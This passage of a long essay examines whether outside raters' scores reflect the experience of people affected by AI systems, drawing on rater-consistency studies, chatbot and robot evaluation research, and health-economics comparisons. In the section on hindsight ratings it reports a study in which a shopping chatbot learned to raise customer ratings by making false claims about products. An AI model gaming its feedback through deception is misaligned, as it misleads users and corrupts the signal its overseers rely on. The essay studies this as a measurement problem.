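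East Asian and Latinx groups were worst at ordering images when judged against the trained raters' labels, though they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups. But when the researchers judged each group against the rest of the crowd, Black groups scored lowest on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may have covered harms to historically marginalised groups that the crowd as a whole missed.

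They also tested their measures on 107,620 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, again judging each group against the rest of the crowd. LGBTQ+ groups and groups who said religion was important to them were worse at ordering. Raters aged 18 to 24 did best on the two measures combined, perhaps because they knew the slang.

A low result therefore means that a group disagrees with the chosen reference, which may be wrong. Mishra and colleagues say that nobody should use their measures to exclude groups. If the resident, who was there, scores a close pass as serious and a hundred contractors who were not there score it as trivial, she will look like an unresponsive rater.

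### The same question twice

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same questions about several political issues were only weakly related over time. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists later showed that people also construct preferences on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.

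Ghafouri and colleagues think that both things happen when people rate AI systems. They searched PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, for cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange more than once. In 44 cases the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The researchers sorted these cases into four types:

| Type of response | What lies behind it | One person's scores for the same reply | Cases |
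|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion; the task requires an answer | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot, which depends on what stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
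| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet settled | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 |

These counts do not show that most ratings are non-attitudes, because the researchers looked only at scores that had changed, which excluded every stable preference. They also had to guess why raters gave each answer. They classed the scores for "Hello" as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain them, but the rater may have had a reason they missed. How often scores change is also uncertain. For similar exchanges in PRISM, the figure was 20 per cent in the main analysis and 55 per cent in a check that used a much larger set of pairs.

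To check new data, a developer can repeat an item later, reword it, change the order of its options, or compare a person's answers to different items that involve the same value. Large changes on a repeated item suggest a non-attitude, and large changes after rewording suggest a constructed preference. Repeating one item in 20, with at least 20 others in between, would add about $250 to a $5,000 rating job.

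PluriHarms already contained three pairs of requests for the same thing in different words. In 16.7 per cent of comparisons, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey on wording, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of requests. They report that about 13 per cent of participants (two people) gave scores at least 15 points apart.

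None of these checks would catch raters who interpret the question differently from one another but apply their own interpretations consistently. If one contractor takes "considerate driving" to mean a smooth ride and another takes it to mean a quiet street, both can pass, and the developer may mistake their disagreement for a difference in values.

### Changed minds and noise

People can also change their answers for good reasons. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to distinguish such changes from noise by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognise them. The analysis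 covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave to each of the eight features. They ran the models from two sessions on 10,000 random pairs of patients and calculated

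stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

This measure is 1 if the two models always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. If a person's answers vary but their model stays the same, they are probably making careless mistakes or choosing between options they rate almost equally. A change in the model may mean their view has changed.

Dividing people at the median on each measure gave four groups. Both answers and models were stable for 147 people and unstable for 153. Another 55 had unstable answers but stable models, and 49 had the reverse. People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a developer should prefer their later answers, or they may have got tired and taken a short cut, in which case the earlier answers are better.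 Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which happened from choices alone and also need people's reasons.

They also argue that unstable answers are not just random noise, because people changed their answers more often on difficult choices. But random slips would produce the same pattern. Under the formula for comparing clips, someone with fixed values who faces the same choice twice will give different answers 39 per cent of the time if one option leads by one point, but only 9 per cent if it leads by three. Slips also make the fitted models less accurate, so some people's models may have changed when their views had not.

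The models from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. This is better evidence of real change, since slips alone would not explain it, though the correlation was weak, at −0.12. Instability still matters to anyone training a system on these choices. One kind of AI model, trained on each person's own answers, was wrong 16 percentage points more often for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both.

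Someone who changes their mind about who deserves a kidney may have improved their moral view, and the new view is then the right one to record. For a remote rater, the distinction between reconsidering and being inconsistent matters less. If a contractor gives a clip of a woman at the kerb six in March and three in April, he may have had good reasons to reconsider, but at least one score is wrong as an estimate of her welfare, because what happened to her hasn't changed.

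### Removing inconsistent raters

One remedy for inconsistent ratings is to drop the raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing this in PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of requests and moved mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100.

The 13 points are the difference between the harm scores of the more consistent half of the annotators, who scored higher, and those of the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. The verdicts come from simulated panels of five. In the detailed results, 17 verdicts changed when all five members came from the more consistent half, but 11 also changed when all five came from the less consistent half. This shows that verdicts depend on who is on the panel, but it doesn't show that the more consistent half is right.

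The way they measured inconsistency raises a further problem. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person

inconsistency = variance of scores within a theme / average variance of random batches of that person's scores.

A rater who gives 90 to every request about cruelty to animals and 10 to every request about privacy has an inconsistency of zero, because his scores never vary within a theme. Yet he ignores whether the animal is teased or tortured. A rater who gives 40 to the teasing and 95 to the torture counts as less consistent, so filtering on this measure could remove the people who pay most attention to severity.

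Recruiting different people is unlikely to make ratings more consistent, because age, income, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences in inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether filtering produces a better AI system.

### Errors that raters share

Consistency checks are weakest against errors that many raters make together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that strain may cause such errors. Their hypothesis is that raters under prolonged stress come to prefer chatbot replies that offer immediate emotional support. If p is the chance that an unstrained rater prefers such a reply, f is the share of ratings made under strain, and d is the change that strain causes, the average becomes

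p + f × d.

If strain affects a fifth of the ratings and raises the preference for one option by 15 percentage points in those ratings, an even split becomes 53 to 47 overall. Hiring more raters under the same conditions won't remove this shift.

These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no data, but they propose an audit that would measure emotional language in chatbots' replies to 200 prompts, and they plan to try it on three versions of one publicly available model. The trial could show whether the measures work. To show that strain caused a pattern, researchers would need records of individual raters over time or a controlled experiment. The evidence that this kind of work is stressful comes mainly from content moderation, where people view violent and abusive material, and not from comparing chatbot replies.

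Fatigue could plausibly affect raters' scores, so developers have reason to consider it when they schedule repeated clips. A contractor who sees a clip at the end of two long shifts may give it the same score both times because he is equally tired. If he sees it once early in a shift and once late, the developer is more likely to notice any difference that fatigue makes.

Even a rested and attentive rater can be consistently wrong, for example by giving every clip without a collision six out of seven. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency is not sufficient for validity, but they call it necessary. For the average of a panel, it isn't even that. Suppose n raters score an event independently, b is the gap between the score they tend towards and the true loss to the resident, and σ is the typical spread of their scores. The expected squared error of their average is

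b² + σ²/n.

If the resident lost 6 points and sixteen raters all put the loss at 2, their bias b is 4, their spread σ is 0, and the expected squared error of their average is 16. If sixteen other raters scatter around the correct answer with a spread of 4, the expected squared error of their average is only 1. The raters who agree on 2 would pass every consistency check, and a developer might well drop the others as unreliable. Repeated and reworded clips help to estimate σ but not b, because b depends on what the resident lost.

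## Paired ratings by outside observers and participants

To find out how closely outsiders' scores match participants' experience, researchers need two scores for the same event, one from a participant and one from someone who only saw the record. These pairs are easy to collect for chatbot conversations, because a transcript contains every word exchanged. An outsider who reads one has much more information than a contractor who watches ten seconds of street footage.

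### The same conversations, scored twice

In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) started with 1,920 short conversations between people and four chatbots. The people had acted out emotional situations that researchers assigned them, then scored each conversation overall and on qualities such as empathy and politeness. Svikhnushina and Pu paid online workers to read the transcripts and answer the same questions. Three workers rated each conversation.

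For single conversations, the outsiders' scores had a correlation of 0.32 with the participants' own, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When the researchers averaged each chatbot's scores and compared the averages, the correlation was 0.97. But the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the averages, was 0.61, and with so few chatbots a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.11).

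The outsiders hardly agreed with one another either. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. It was 0.11 for the overall score and 0.05 for politeness, even though the researchers had rejected a quarter of the submitted work as unreliable.

This disagreement limits how well the outsiders could have done. If r is the reliability of one rater's score, the reliability of the average of k raters is

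k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

and the average cannot be expected to correlate with anything by more than the square root of that. Treating 0.11 as the reliability of one score, the average of three outsiders has a reliability of 0.27 and a ceiling of 0.52. Dividing 0.32 by 0.52 gives 0.62, which is roughly the correlation that a very large panel of outsiders might have reached.

GPT-4, a language model that scored the same transcripts, did nearly as well by itself, with a correlation of 0.58 for single conversations. Its instructions gave it an advantage over the human outsiders. They came from an earlier study, *Approximating Online Human Evaluation of Social Chatbots with Prompting* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2023), which tested several sets of instructions to see which best reproduced participants' scores for these same four chatbots. Human outsiders might also improve if they first saw how participants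 had scored similar cases.

The participants were a weak standard of comparison in one respect, because they were acting. Their scores reflect how well a reply suited an assigned role, and someone in real distress might have scored it differently. The chatbots date from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and outsiders may have found these crude systems easier to tell apart than they would current ones.

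### Why averages can agree when single scores do not

Suppose a participant's score is the chatbot's general quality plus something peculiar to that conversation. An outsider's score is the same general quality plus an error that has nothing to do with how the conversation went for the participant. Let Q be the variance in quality between chatbots and V the variance of everything else, which for simplicity is the same for both people. If we average m conversations for each chatbot, the expected correlation between the two sets of averages is about

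Q / (Q + V/m).

If V is slightly more than twice Q, the correlation is 0.32 for single conversations, 0.82 for averages of ten and over 0.99 for averages of 480, the number of conversations each chatbot had. The outsiders in this example know only how good each chatbot generally is. Their averages therefore correlate almost perfectly with the participants' averages, even though they could not tell which of a chatbot's users were satisfied.

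The real outsiders may have been better than this, but Svikhnushina and Pu do not report the correlations within a single chatbot that would settle the question. Ratings from outsiders of this kind are good enough for a developer choosing between two cars, but not for one who wants to know which of a car's manoeuvres frightened people.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that outsiders share. Participants' scores depended on whether the assigned situation was happy or unhappy, but the outsiders' scores showed no detectable effect. Adding more conversations of both kinds would not have restored the difference, and averaging over all of them would have hidden it.

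The 0.97 correlation is weak evidence even about whole systems, because it rests on so few of them. The published p-values are consistent with eight data points, probably the four chatbots in happy and unhappy situations. Two points for the same chatbot are hardly independent. If only four points are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.97 runs from about 0.13 to almost 1.

One unusual chatbot can also produce most of such a correlation. Here are invented averages on a three-point scale:

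| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C | Chatbot D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Outsiders | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0.97, because everyone can see that D is far better than the rest. The rank correlation is only 0.2, because the outsiders put the other three in the wrong order. Svikhnushina and Pu prefer the Pearson figure because, unlike a ranking, it preserves the size of the gap between the best and worst systems. That is reasonable, but developers mostly compare this month's version of a car with last month's, and those two are more like A and B than like A and D.

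If outsiders gave each chatbot half the participants' score plus one point, they would underestimate every difference between chatbots by half, but both correlations would still be exactly 1.

### Newer chatbots

Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, ran a similar comparison with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are much more fluent than the four older chatbots though no longer current. Crowd workers held 314 conversations of about twenty messages. In half of them, the worker described an emotional experience of their own, which is better than acting out someone else's. In the rest, the worker asked about a topic such as the piano. Three outsiders then scored 96 of the conversations, with instructions to answer as if they were the user. The correlations between users' and outsiders' answers to the same question were:

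| Question | Emotional experience | Factual topic |
|---|---|---|
| Did you like the conversation? | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Was the system consistent? | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Was its style similar to yours? | −0.28 | 0.01 |
| Did it show understanding? | 0.27 | – |
| Was it engaging? | – | 0.14 |

Only the correlation of 0.35 was statistically significant. Disagreement among the outsiders partly explains the weak correlations, though less than it did with the older chatbots. For liking in the emotional conversations, alpha was 0.20, so the ceiling on the correlation for three outsiders is about 0.65. Dividing the observed 0.14 by that ceiling gives only 0.21, so a larger panel would have helped little.

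One conversation suggests what outsiders miss. A user began rather formally, talking about doing their taxes, and the system replied in a breezy style ("Ah, taxes!"). Later the user became more casual too. The outsiders rated the similarity of style 4.33 out of five on average, while the user rated it two. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the outsiders noticed the two styles converging, while the user remembered having had to adapt. This is a guess about one case, but outsiders watching a clip of a street could easily miss the same kind of effort. When the woman pulls her son back from the kerb, the car passes without braking, and the clip looks calm because she moved.

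Outsiders may do better when asked about something in the record. In the factual conversations, their consistency scores correlated at 0.47 with how much users liked the conversation, compared with 0.35 for their guesses at how much users liked it. The 0.47 is the second highest of 32 correlations in a small sample, so the finding needs repeating. If it holds up, developers would do better to ask contractors what the car did, such as how close it came, and to learn from residents how much that matters.

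### One impression for every question

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) looked only at agreement among outsiders. (This is Michael Müller of Innsbruck, not the Müller who wrote the train study.) More than a hundred crowd workers read 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. About five workers scored each conversation on 18 qualities from the point of view of the person seeking a film.

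Raters differed so much in strictness that, for most qualities, the usual measure of absolute agreement came out at zero. Müller and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the conversations, how much from the raters' habits and how much from neither. The reliability of one score is then

conversation variance / (conversation variance + rater variance + remaining variance).

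With five raters, the last two terms shrink to a fifth of their size. The results for some of the qualities were:

| Quality | One rater | Average of about five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

In the study by Müller and colleagues, outsiders judged practical qualities more consistently than social ones. The study can't show whether they also judged them more accurately, because it has no scores from the people who were looking for a film. It could therefore test only reliability. Svikhnushina and Pu had participants' scores, as did Numaya and colleagues, so both groups could test validity. The transcripts Müller and colleagues used also contained no AI system.

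They also found that many of the 18 qualities could be reduced to a few. Ratings of satisfaction, trust, intention to use the system and intention to buy rose and fell together so closely that they amounted to one judgment, and most of the other qualities were strongly correlated with it. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a rater forms an overall impression and answers more specific questions based on it.

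Some of this overlap may be real, since a recommender who understands what you want will probably also be useful and earn your trust. Participants' answers overlap as well. Among Numaya's users, liking a conversation correlated at 0.75 with similarity of style in the emotional conversations and at 0.80 with engagingness in the factual ones. A study would need both groups' answers to all the questions to show that outsiders blur distinctions that participants make.

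The halo effect is still a problem for a developer who adds a question about the woman to the contractor's form. A contractor who has just given the trip six out of seven for smooth driving may give six for consideration towards pedestrians without looking at the kerb again. It might help to put the question about her first, or to give it to a different contractor who never scores the driving.

### Robots on a screen and in front of you

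A transcript leaves out tone of voice and facial expression, but a video of a physical machine leaves out more, including its size and how close it feels. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (Rueben, Bernieri and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier experiment in which people's reactions to a robot approaching them agreed well with reactions to a video of it. More recent studies partly support this finding.

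In *VID2REAL HRI*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024) filmed a four-legged robot that needed somebody to press a button and open a door for it. They shot the videos from the position of a person walking up to the door, and asked 385 online viewers to imagine being that person. In one video the robot waited, and in others it turned its head towards the person, asked for help aloud, or did both. The researchers then had 26 volunteers walk up to the same door, where half met the silent robot and half met the robot that turned and spoke.

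| | Robot waits silently | Robot turns and asks |
|---|---|---|
| Social intelligence, online viewers (out of 5) | 3.15 | 3.83 |
| Social intelligence, people at the door (out of 5) | 3.43 | 3.95 |
| "I would have responded like the person in the video" (out of 5) | 3.37 | 4.38 |
| People at the door who opened it | 1 of 13 | 11 of 13 |

The video ratings correctly predicted that people would find the second robot more socially intelligent and would help it more, but they were less informative about how many would help. The researchers used the third row as their measure of willingness to help. For the silent robot, the average was slightly on the side of agreement, yet only one person in thirteen opened the door. An average agreement score and a count of opened doors are different measures, so the size of the error is unclear, but the ratings overstated how much people would help, as answers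 to other hypothetical questions often do.

Outsiders passed the live test, but it was easy because, as with the four chatbots, the options were far apart. The researchers chose the two versions that viewers had found most different, which made it possible to detect the difference with so few people. They calculated that distinguishing the robot that only spoke from the one that only turned its head would have taken 6,902 participants.

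A recording can show a rater more than the person on the spot noticed, as well as less. Some volunteers at the door never saw the robot turn its head and only heard it speak, but a camera pointed at the robot shows every viewer the gesture. Similarly, if a car flashes its lights to let the woman cross while she is looking at her son, the contractor may give the car credit for a signal she didn't see.

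Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024), in *Too good to be true*, compared a photograph with real encounters. A man or a small humanoid robot offered people a leftover cookie, in some cases with two dollars for eating it. The researchers expected the money to make people suspicious. Online, 466 Americans saw a picture and a short description and said whether they would eat the cookie. At a university in New Zealand, 224 passers-by got the offer in person without knowing that it was an experiment. The shares who accepted, worked out from the published statistical model, were:

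| | Man, cookie | Man, cookie and $2 | Robot, cookie | Robot, cookie and $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 26% | 12% | 53% | 40% |
| In person | 65% | 24% | 61% | 30% |

Adding money to the offer put people off in every comparison, as responses to the photograph had predicted. Those responses also suggested that people would much rather take a cookie from a robot than from a man, but people showed no such preference in person.

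The in-person row leaves out everyone who kept walking. When the live robot called out, 388 people noticed it but ignored it, while only 17 ignored the man. If we count these people as refusals, about 10 per cent of those the robot addressed took its offer, against 38 per cent for the man, the reverse of the online result. Some of the 388 may not have realised that the robot was talking to them, so its figure is rough. The online form let respondents choose only whether to eat the cookie, not whether to walk past or keep ten metres away from the robot, as some people did in person.

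People's reasons differed too. About 35 per cent of the online group said they don't take food from strangers, compared with 3 per cent of the people on campus. On campus, 11 per cent said they weren't hungry, a reason only one person gave online. People who imagined the scene seem to have thought of a general rule, while those who were there also thought about whether they wanted a cookie.

Lebrun and colleagues could not separate the effect of the photograph from the differences between their two groups. The Americans varied in age and were imagining a stranger on a walk, while most of the New Zealanders were students on their own campus, which is a safer place to accept food. The results give reason to be cautious about ratings made on a screen, but they don't reliably measure the size of the error.

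Facts missing from a recording can matter as much as the medium. In the first experiment by Rueben and colleagues, 64 people watched the same animation of a remotely controlled robot opening a refrigerator in a home. Half had read that the operator was their sister, and half that it was a home appraiser they had never met. The first group was much more comfortable with what they saw. A resident knows, or thinks she knows, who runs the cars on her street and whether they have caused trouble before. Unless someone tells the contractor this background, he is rating a different event from the one she experienced.

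### Ratings after the outcome is known

The conversations and encounters described so far lasted a few minutes, and participants rated them immediately. But a person may be pleased with a chatbot's advice and regret it a week later. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether ratings given before the consequences are known reward the wrong behaviour.

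Researchers trained shopping chatbots in two ways, with a larger language model playing the customers. One chatbot learned from ratings the simulated customers gave at the end of a conversation. The other learned from ratings the customers gave after a simulation showed them whether the product they bought did what they needed.

Then 200 people tried one or the other. Each was assigned a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about three products whose features were hidden. They decided whether to buy and rated the service out of five. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product.

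The researchers also scored the quality of each decision. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price the customer could have paid for one, divided by the price they did pay, so the best possible choice scored 1.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
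| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who saw only the first row would have judged the two chatbots equally good, but customers of the first chatbot would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. Immediate ratings were significantly related to the quality of customers' decisions for the second chatbot but not for the first. Immediate ratings are thus least informative about a system that has learned to raise them, because they include a customer's forecast, which a chatbot can raise by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution.

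Hindsight feedback corrects only for problems that raters learn about. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a suitable one for $950 without mentioning another for $770. Simulated customers had learned whether their own purchase was suitable, but not what else they could have bought, so training did little to reward mentioning the cheaper one. The human participants also had less at stake than real shoppers, because they spent no money of their own and read about the outcome rather than living with an unsuitable television.

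Hindsight can help or hurt the contractor's judgment. If he learns that the car's detour made an ambulance late, or that the clip shows the thirtieth car of the day, he can correct a score that looked right after ten seconds. But he already knows that the car hit nobody, which the woman did not know when she was frightened. He would judge a harm that consists of uncertainty better if he stopped the clip when she reached for her son, scored that moment, and only then saw the rest.

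### Users are not bystanders

The participants in all these studies were users, volunteers or passers-by offered a gift. The passers-by come closest to bystanders, since they had not agreed to take part, but no outsider rated their encounters. The online group said what they themselves would do, as did the viewers of the robot at the door. None of the studies asked outsiders to judge how an AI system had affected someone who had not chosen to deal with it, and then compared their answers with that person's own. The studies measure how much outsiders' answers differ from participants', and the difference between outsiders and unwilling bystanders could be larger or smaller.

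The gap between outsiders' and participants' ratings may well be larger for a woman filmed by a passing car than for a chatbot user. Half of a chat transcript is in the user's own words, while the car's clip mostly shows the road, and the woman appears for a second or two and says nothing. Outsiders who read a conversation about films know what the user wanted, but a contractor watching the clip doesn't know whether the woman was crossing, waiting for a bus or trying to get her son to stand still. A user who dislikes a chatbot can close the window, so the worst experiences tend to be short, but the woman still lives on the street where the car was driving.

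On the other hand, outsiders may find it easier to imagine a fright or a night of broken sleep than whether a chatbot's style felt like the user's own. Correlations of 0.14 or 0.32 from conversations therefore can't serve as estimates for events on streets. They do show that giving outsiders the full record and telling them to answer as the user isn't enough to make their score for a single event a good substitute for the participant's.

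## Health research: the public's valuations against patients' own

Patients did not choose their situation and cannot simply leave it. For decades, health economists have compared how patients value life with an illness with how other people value it from a description. The comparison matters because public agencies use such values to decide which treatments to pay for.

### Trading years for health

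Many agencies measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, a year with an illness valued at 0.6 counts as 0.6, and being dead counts as 0.

The time trade-off is a common way to find that value. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a study of a rare skin disease, used the standard version. An interviewer describes a state of health and asks whether the respondent would rather live in it for ten years and then die, or live for a shorter time, t, in full health. The interviewer varies t until the respondent finds the two equally good. The value of the state is then

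t / 10.

In an invented example, a healthy woman hears a description of chronic joint pain and judges ten years with it to be worth six years in full health, so she values the state at 0.6. A man who has had the pain for years judges ten years with it to be worth 8.4 years in full health, a value of 0.84. One treatment would cure the pain for ten years, another would give a dying patient ten more years with the pain, and each costs £84,000.

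| | Value of the state | QALYs from the cure | Cost per QALY | QALYs from ten more years | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy woman | 0.60 | 4.0 | £21,000 | 6.0 | £14,000 |
| Patient | 0.84 | 1.6 | £52,500 | 8.4 | £10,000 |

An agency that pays up to £30,000 per QALY would fund the cure based on the healthy woman's answer but not the patient's. Because the patient rates life with the condition more highly, using the patient's answer lowers the estimated benefit of the cure and raises that of the extra years.

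The healthy woman is asked how many years she would give up to avoid the pain herself, so she is not making a proxy judgment. Her task lies between the Ohio household's vote on its own loss and the contractor's estimate of somebody else's. Nobody loses any years, so researchers can't check the answers against real choices as they did with the trout streams.

### How large the gap is

*Mind the gap*, Peeters's doctoral thesis (2011), includes a meta-analysis first published with Anne Stiggelbout in 2010. It pooled 30 studies in which patients and non-patients valued states of health by the same method. Most of the non-patients were members of the public, and the rest were health professionals or people close to patients. On average, patients gave values a fifth of a standard deviation higher. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient would give a higher value than a randomly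 chosen non-patient about 56 per cent of the time.

The gap depended on the method and on what patients were valuing:

| Method | Comparisons | Patients' average value minus the others' |
|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off, all | 25 | 0.05 |
| Time trade-off, patients valued their own health | 3 | 0.24 |
| Time trade-off, both groups valued a description | 22 | 0.02 |
| Marking a point on a scale | 22 | 0.04 |
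| Standard gamble | 24 | 0.01 |

In the ten-year question, a gap of 0.05 is six months of life and a gap of 0.24 is almost two and a half years. In a standard gamble, people say how great a risk of death they would accept for a chance of full health. The difference for the standard gamble could easily be due to chance.

The gap therefore nearly closed when both groups valued the same description. Patients are also partly outsiders when they value a description. Their agreement with the public shows that both groups read the description in much the same way, but the description may still leave out what it is like to have the illness. Similarly, if contractors and residents watched the same clip of an unfamiliar street and gave it the same score, a developer would learn little about how the people in the clip felt.

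The 0.24 figure comes from only three comparisons, and the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant after Peeters corrected for the number of tests. An earlier paper by Dolders and colleagues, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, found no overall difference, even when comparing patients' values for their actual health with the public's values for imagined states. Peeters suggests that the earlier analysis may have erred by counting several results from the same study separately.

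Later work supports the idea that the size of the gap depends on what people are asked to value. Brazier, Rowen and Karimi (2018), in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, report that people with first-hand experience tend to give higher values than the public, and that the gap is much larger when they value their own health. Mental illness may be an exception, and Peeters excluded studies of it. People who have had mental health problems seem to give them more weight relative to physical problems than the public does, though this evidence comes from valuations of imagined health states.

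Patients and the public can also disagree about which problems are worst, even when their average valuations are similar. In *To What Extent Do Patient Preferences Differ From General Population Preferences?* (2021), 1,700 people with rheumatism or diabetes in Germany and Spain chose between descriptions of health. They gave more weight than the public to mobility, self-care and usual activities, and less to pain and anxiety. An agency could not correct for this by adding a fixed amount to every public value.

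### Why patients and the public differ

The best-known explanation for the difference is adaptation. People who fall ill change how they live, and healthy people often fail to foresee this. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020), a review of the arguments in 82 articles, uses a list of forms of adaptation by Paul Menzel and others. For example, a cyclist who loses the use of his legs may take up wheelchair sport. Others get better at using the abilities they still have, or come to want different things.

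A second explanation is that the description directs attention to what is lost. *Defining health-related quality of life for young wheelchair users* explains that healthy people who put a value on a disability think about the change from their own health to disability. That change is often worst at the start, so they give too much weight to the first weeks and too little to the years that follow. They also overlook parts of life that the disability doesn't affect, such as friendships, because the description doesn't mention them.

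The two groups may also be valuing different things. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values*, a study of dementia, notes that people interpret the same description differently and that patients may fill in details from experience. In Peeters's analysis, the gap was larger when descriptions did not name the illness, though only three studies left the name out.

Illness can also change how people use a scale, which researchers call response shift. Somebody who has spent a month in intensive care may rate an ordinary bad day eight out of ten when they once rated it five, without feeling any better. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspected that the gap between patients' and the public's valuations comes mostly from measurement methods and less from differences in how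 patients and healthy people think.

Adaptation would produce the larger gap for patients' own health, but the gap doesn't prove that adaptation is the cause. Peeters mentions loss aversion, which makes people value a thing more once they have it and could apply to a state of health. The patients may also have been less ill than the people in the descriptions.

Distance also makes it harder to tell bad states apart. Helgesson and colleagues quote an example from Peter Ubel and others about hemiplegia, paralysis of one side of the body. To a healthy person, hemiplegia alone and hemiplegia with loss of speech may both seem so severe that they are almost equally bad. A patient with either condition sees a large difference. A contractor could similarly see too little difference between a street that gets thirty cars at night and one that gets thirty cars with reversing beepers.

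Outsiders may not always exaggerate harm. A written description of pain makes healthy people think about pain, but a clip of a car driving smoothly may not make the contractor think about the woman.

### Relatives who answer for patients

When patients cannot speak for themselves and have not named a decision-maker, most US states direct doctors to a relative. The relative or named decision-maker is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made. This is a proxy judgment in the strict sense, and the person making it may have known the patient for decades.

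Researchers test how well relatives judge a patient's wishes by asking patients whether they would want a treatment in an imagined situation, such as a coma, and separately asking their relatives to predict the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who answer for them. Surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

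*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reports a similar figure, a median agreement of 71 per cent, but the results ranged from 33 to 100 per cent. Some of the studies it covers found that discussion improved accuracy. But according to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), such talks seem mainly to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. If so, the answers they give are no more likely to be right.

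A high rate of agreement can mean little when nearly all patients give the same answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered whether the patient should get a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Surrogates predicted 96 per cent of the patients' answers correctly. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always predicted "yes" would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. Kappa, which like alpha allows for chance agreement, was only 0.18.

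The team behind the 2006 review then compared surrogates with a simple rule. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), they used surveys of the American public to write it. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. It was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4 per cent of the same cases. (Both figures are higher than 68 per cent, probably because the team could use only the easier situations.)

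So on average, surrogates did no better than a rule based on what most people want. But the surrogates and the rule may have been right about different patients, in which case combining them could be more accurate than using either alone. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) argues for a predictor fitted to the individual patient.

A developer could run the same comparison on its raters. Suppose residents have scored some close passes, and the developer uses their average score as its prediction for every new one. If contractors who watch the clips can't predict residents' scores more accurately than that average does, their ratings add nothing to what the developer already knows about the typical case.

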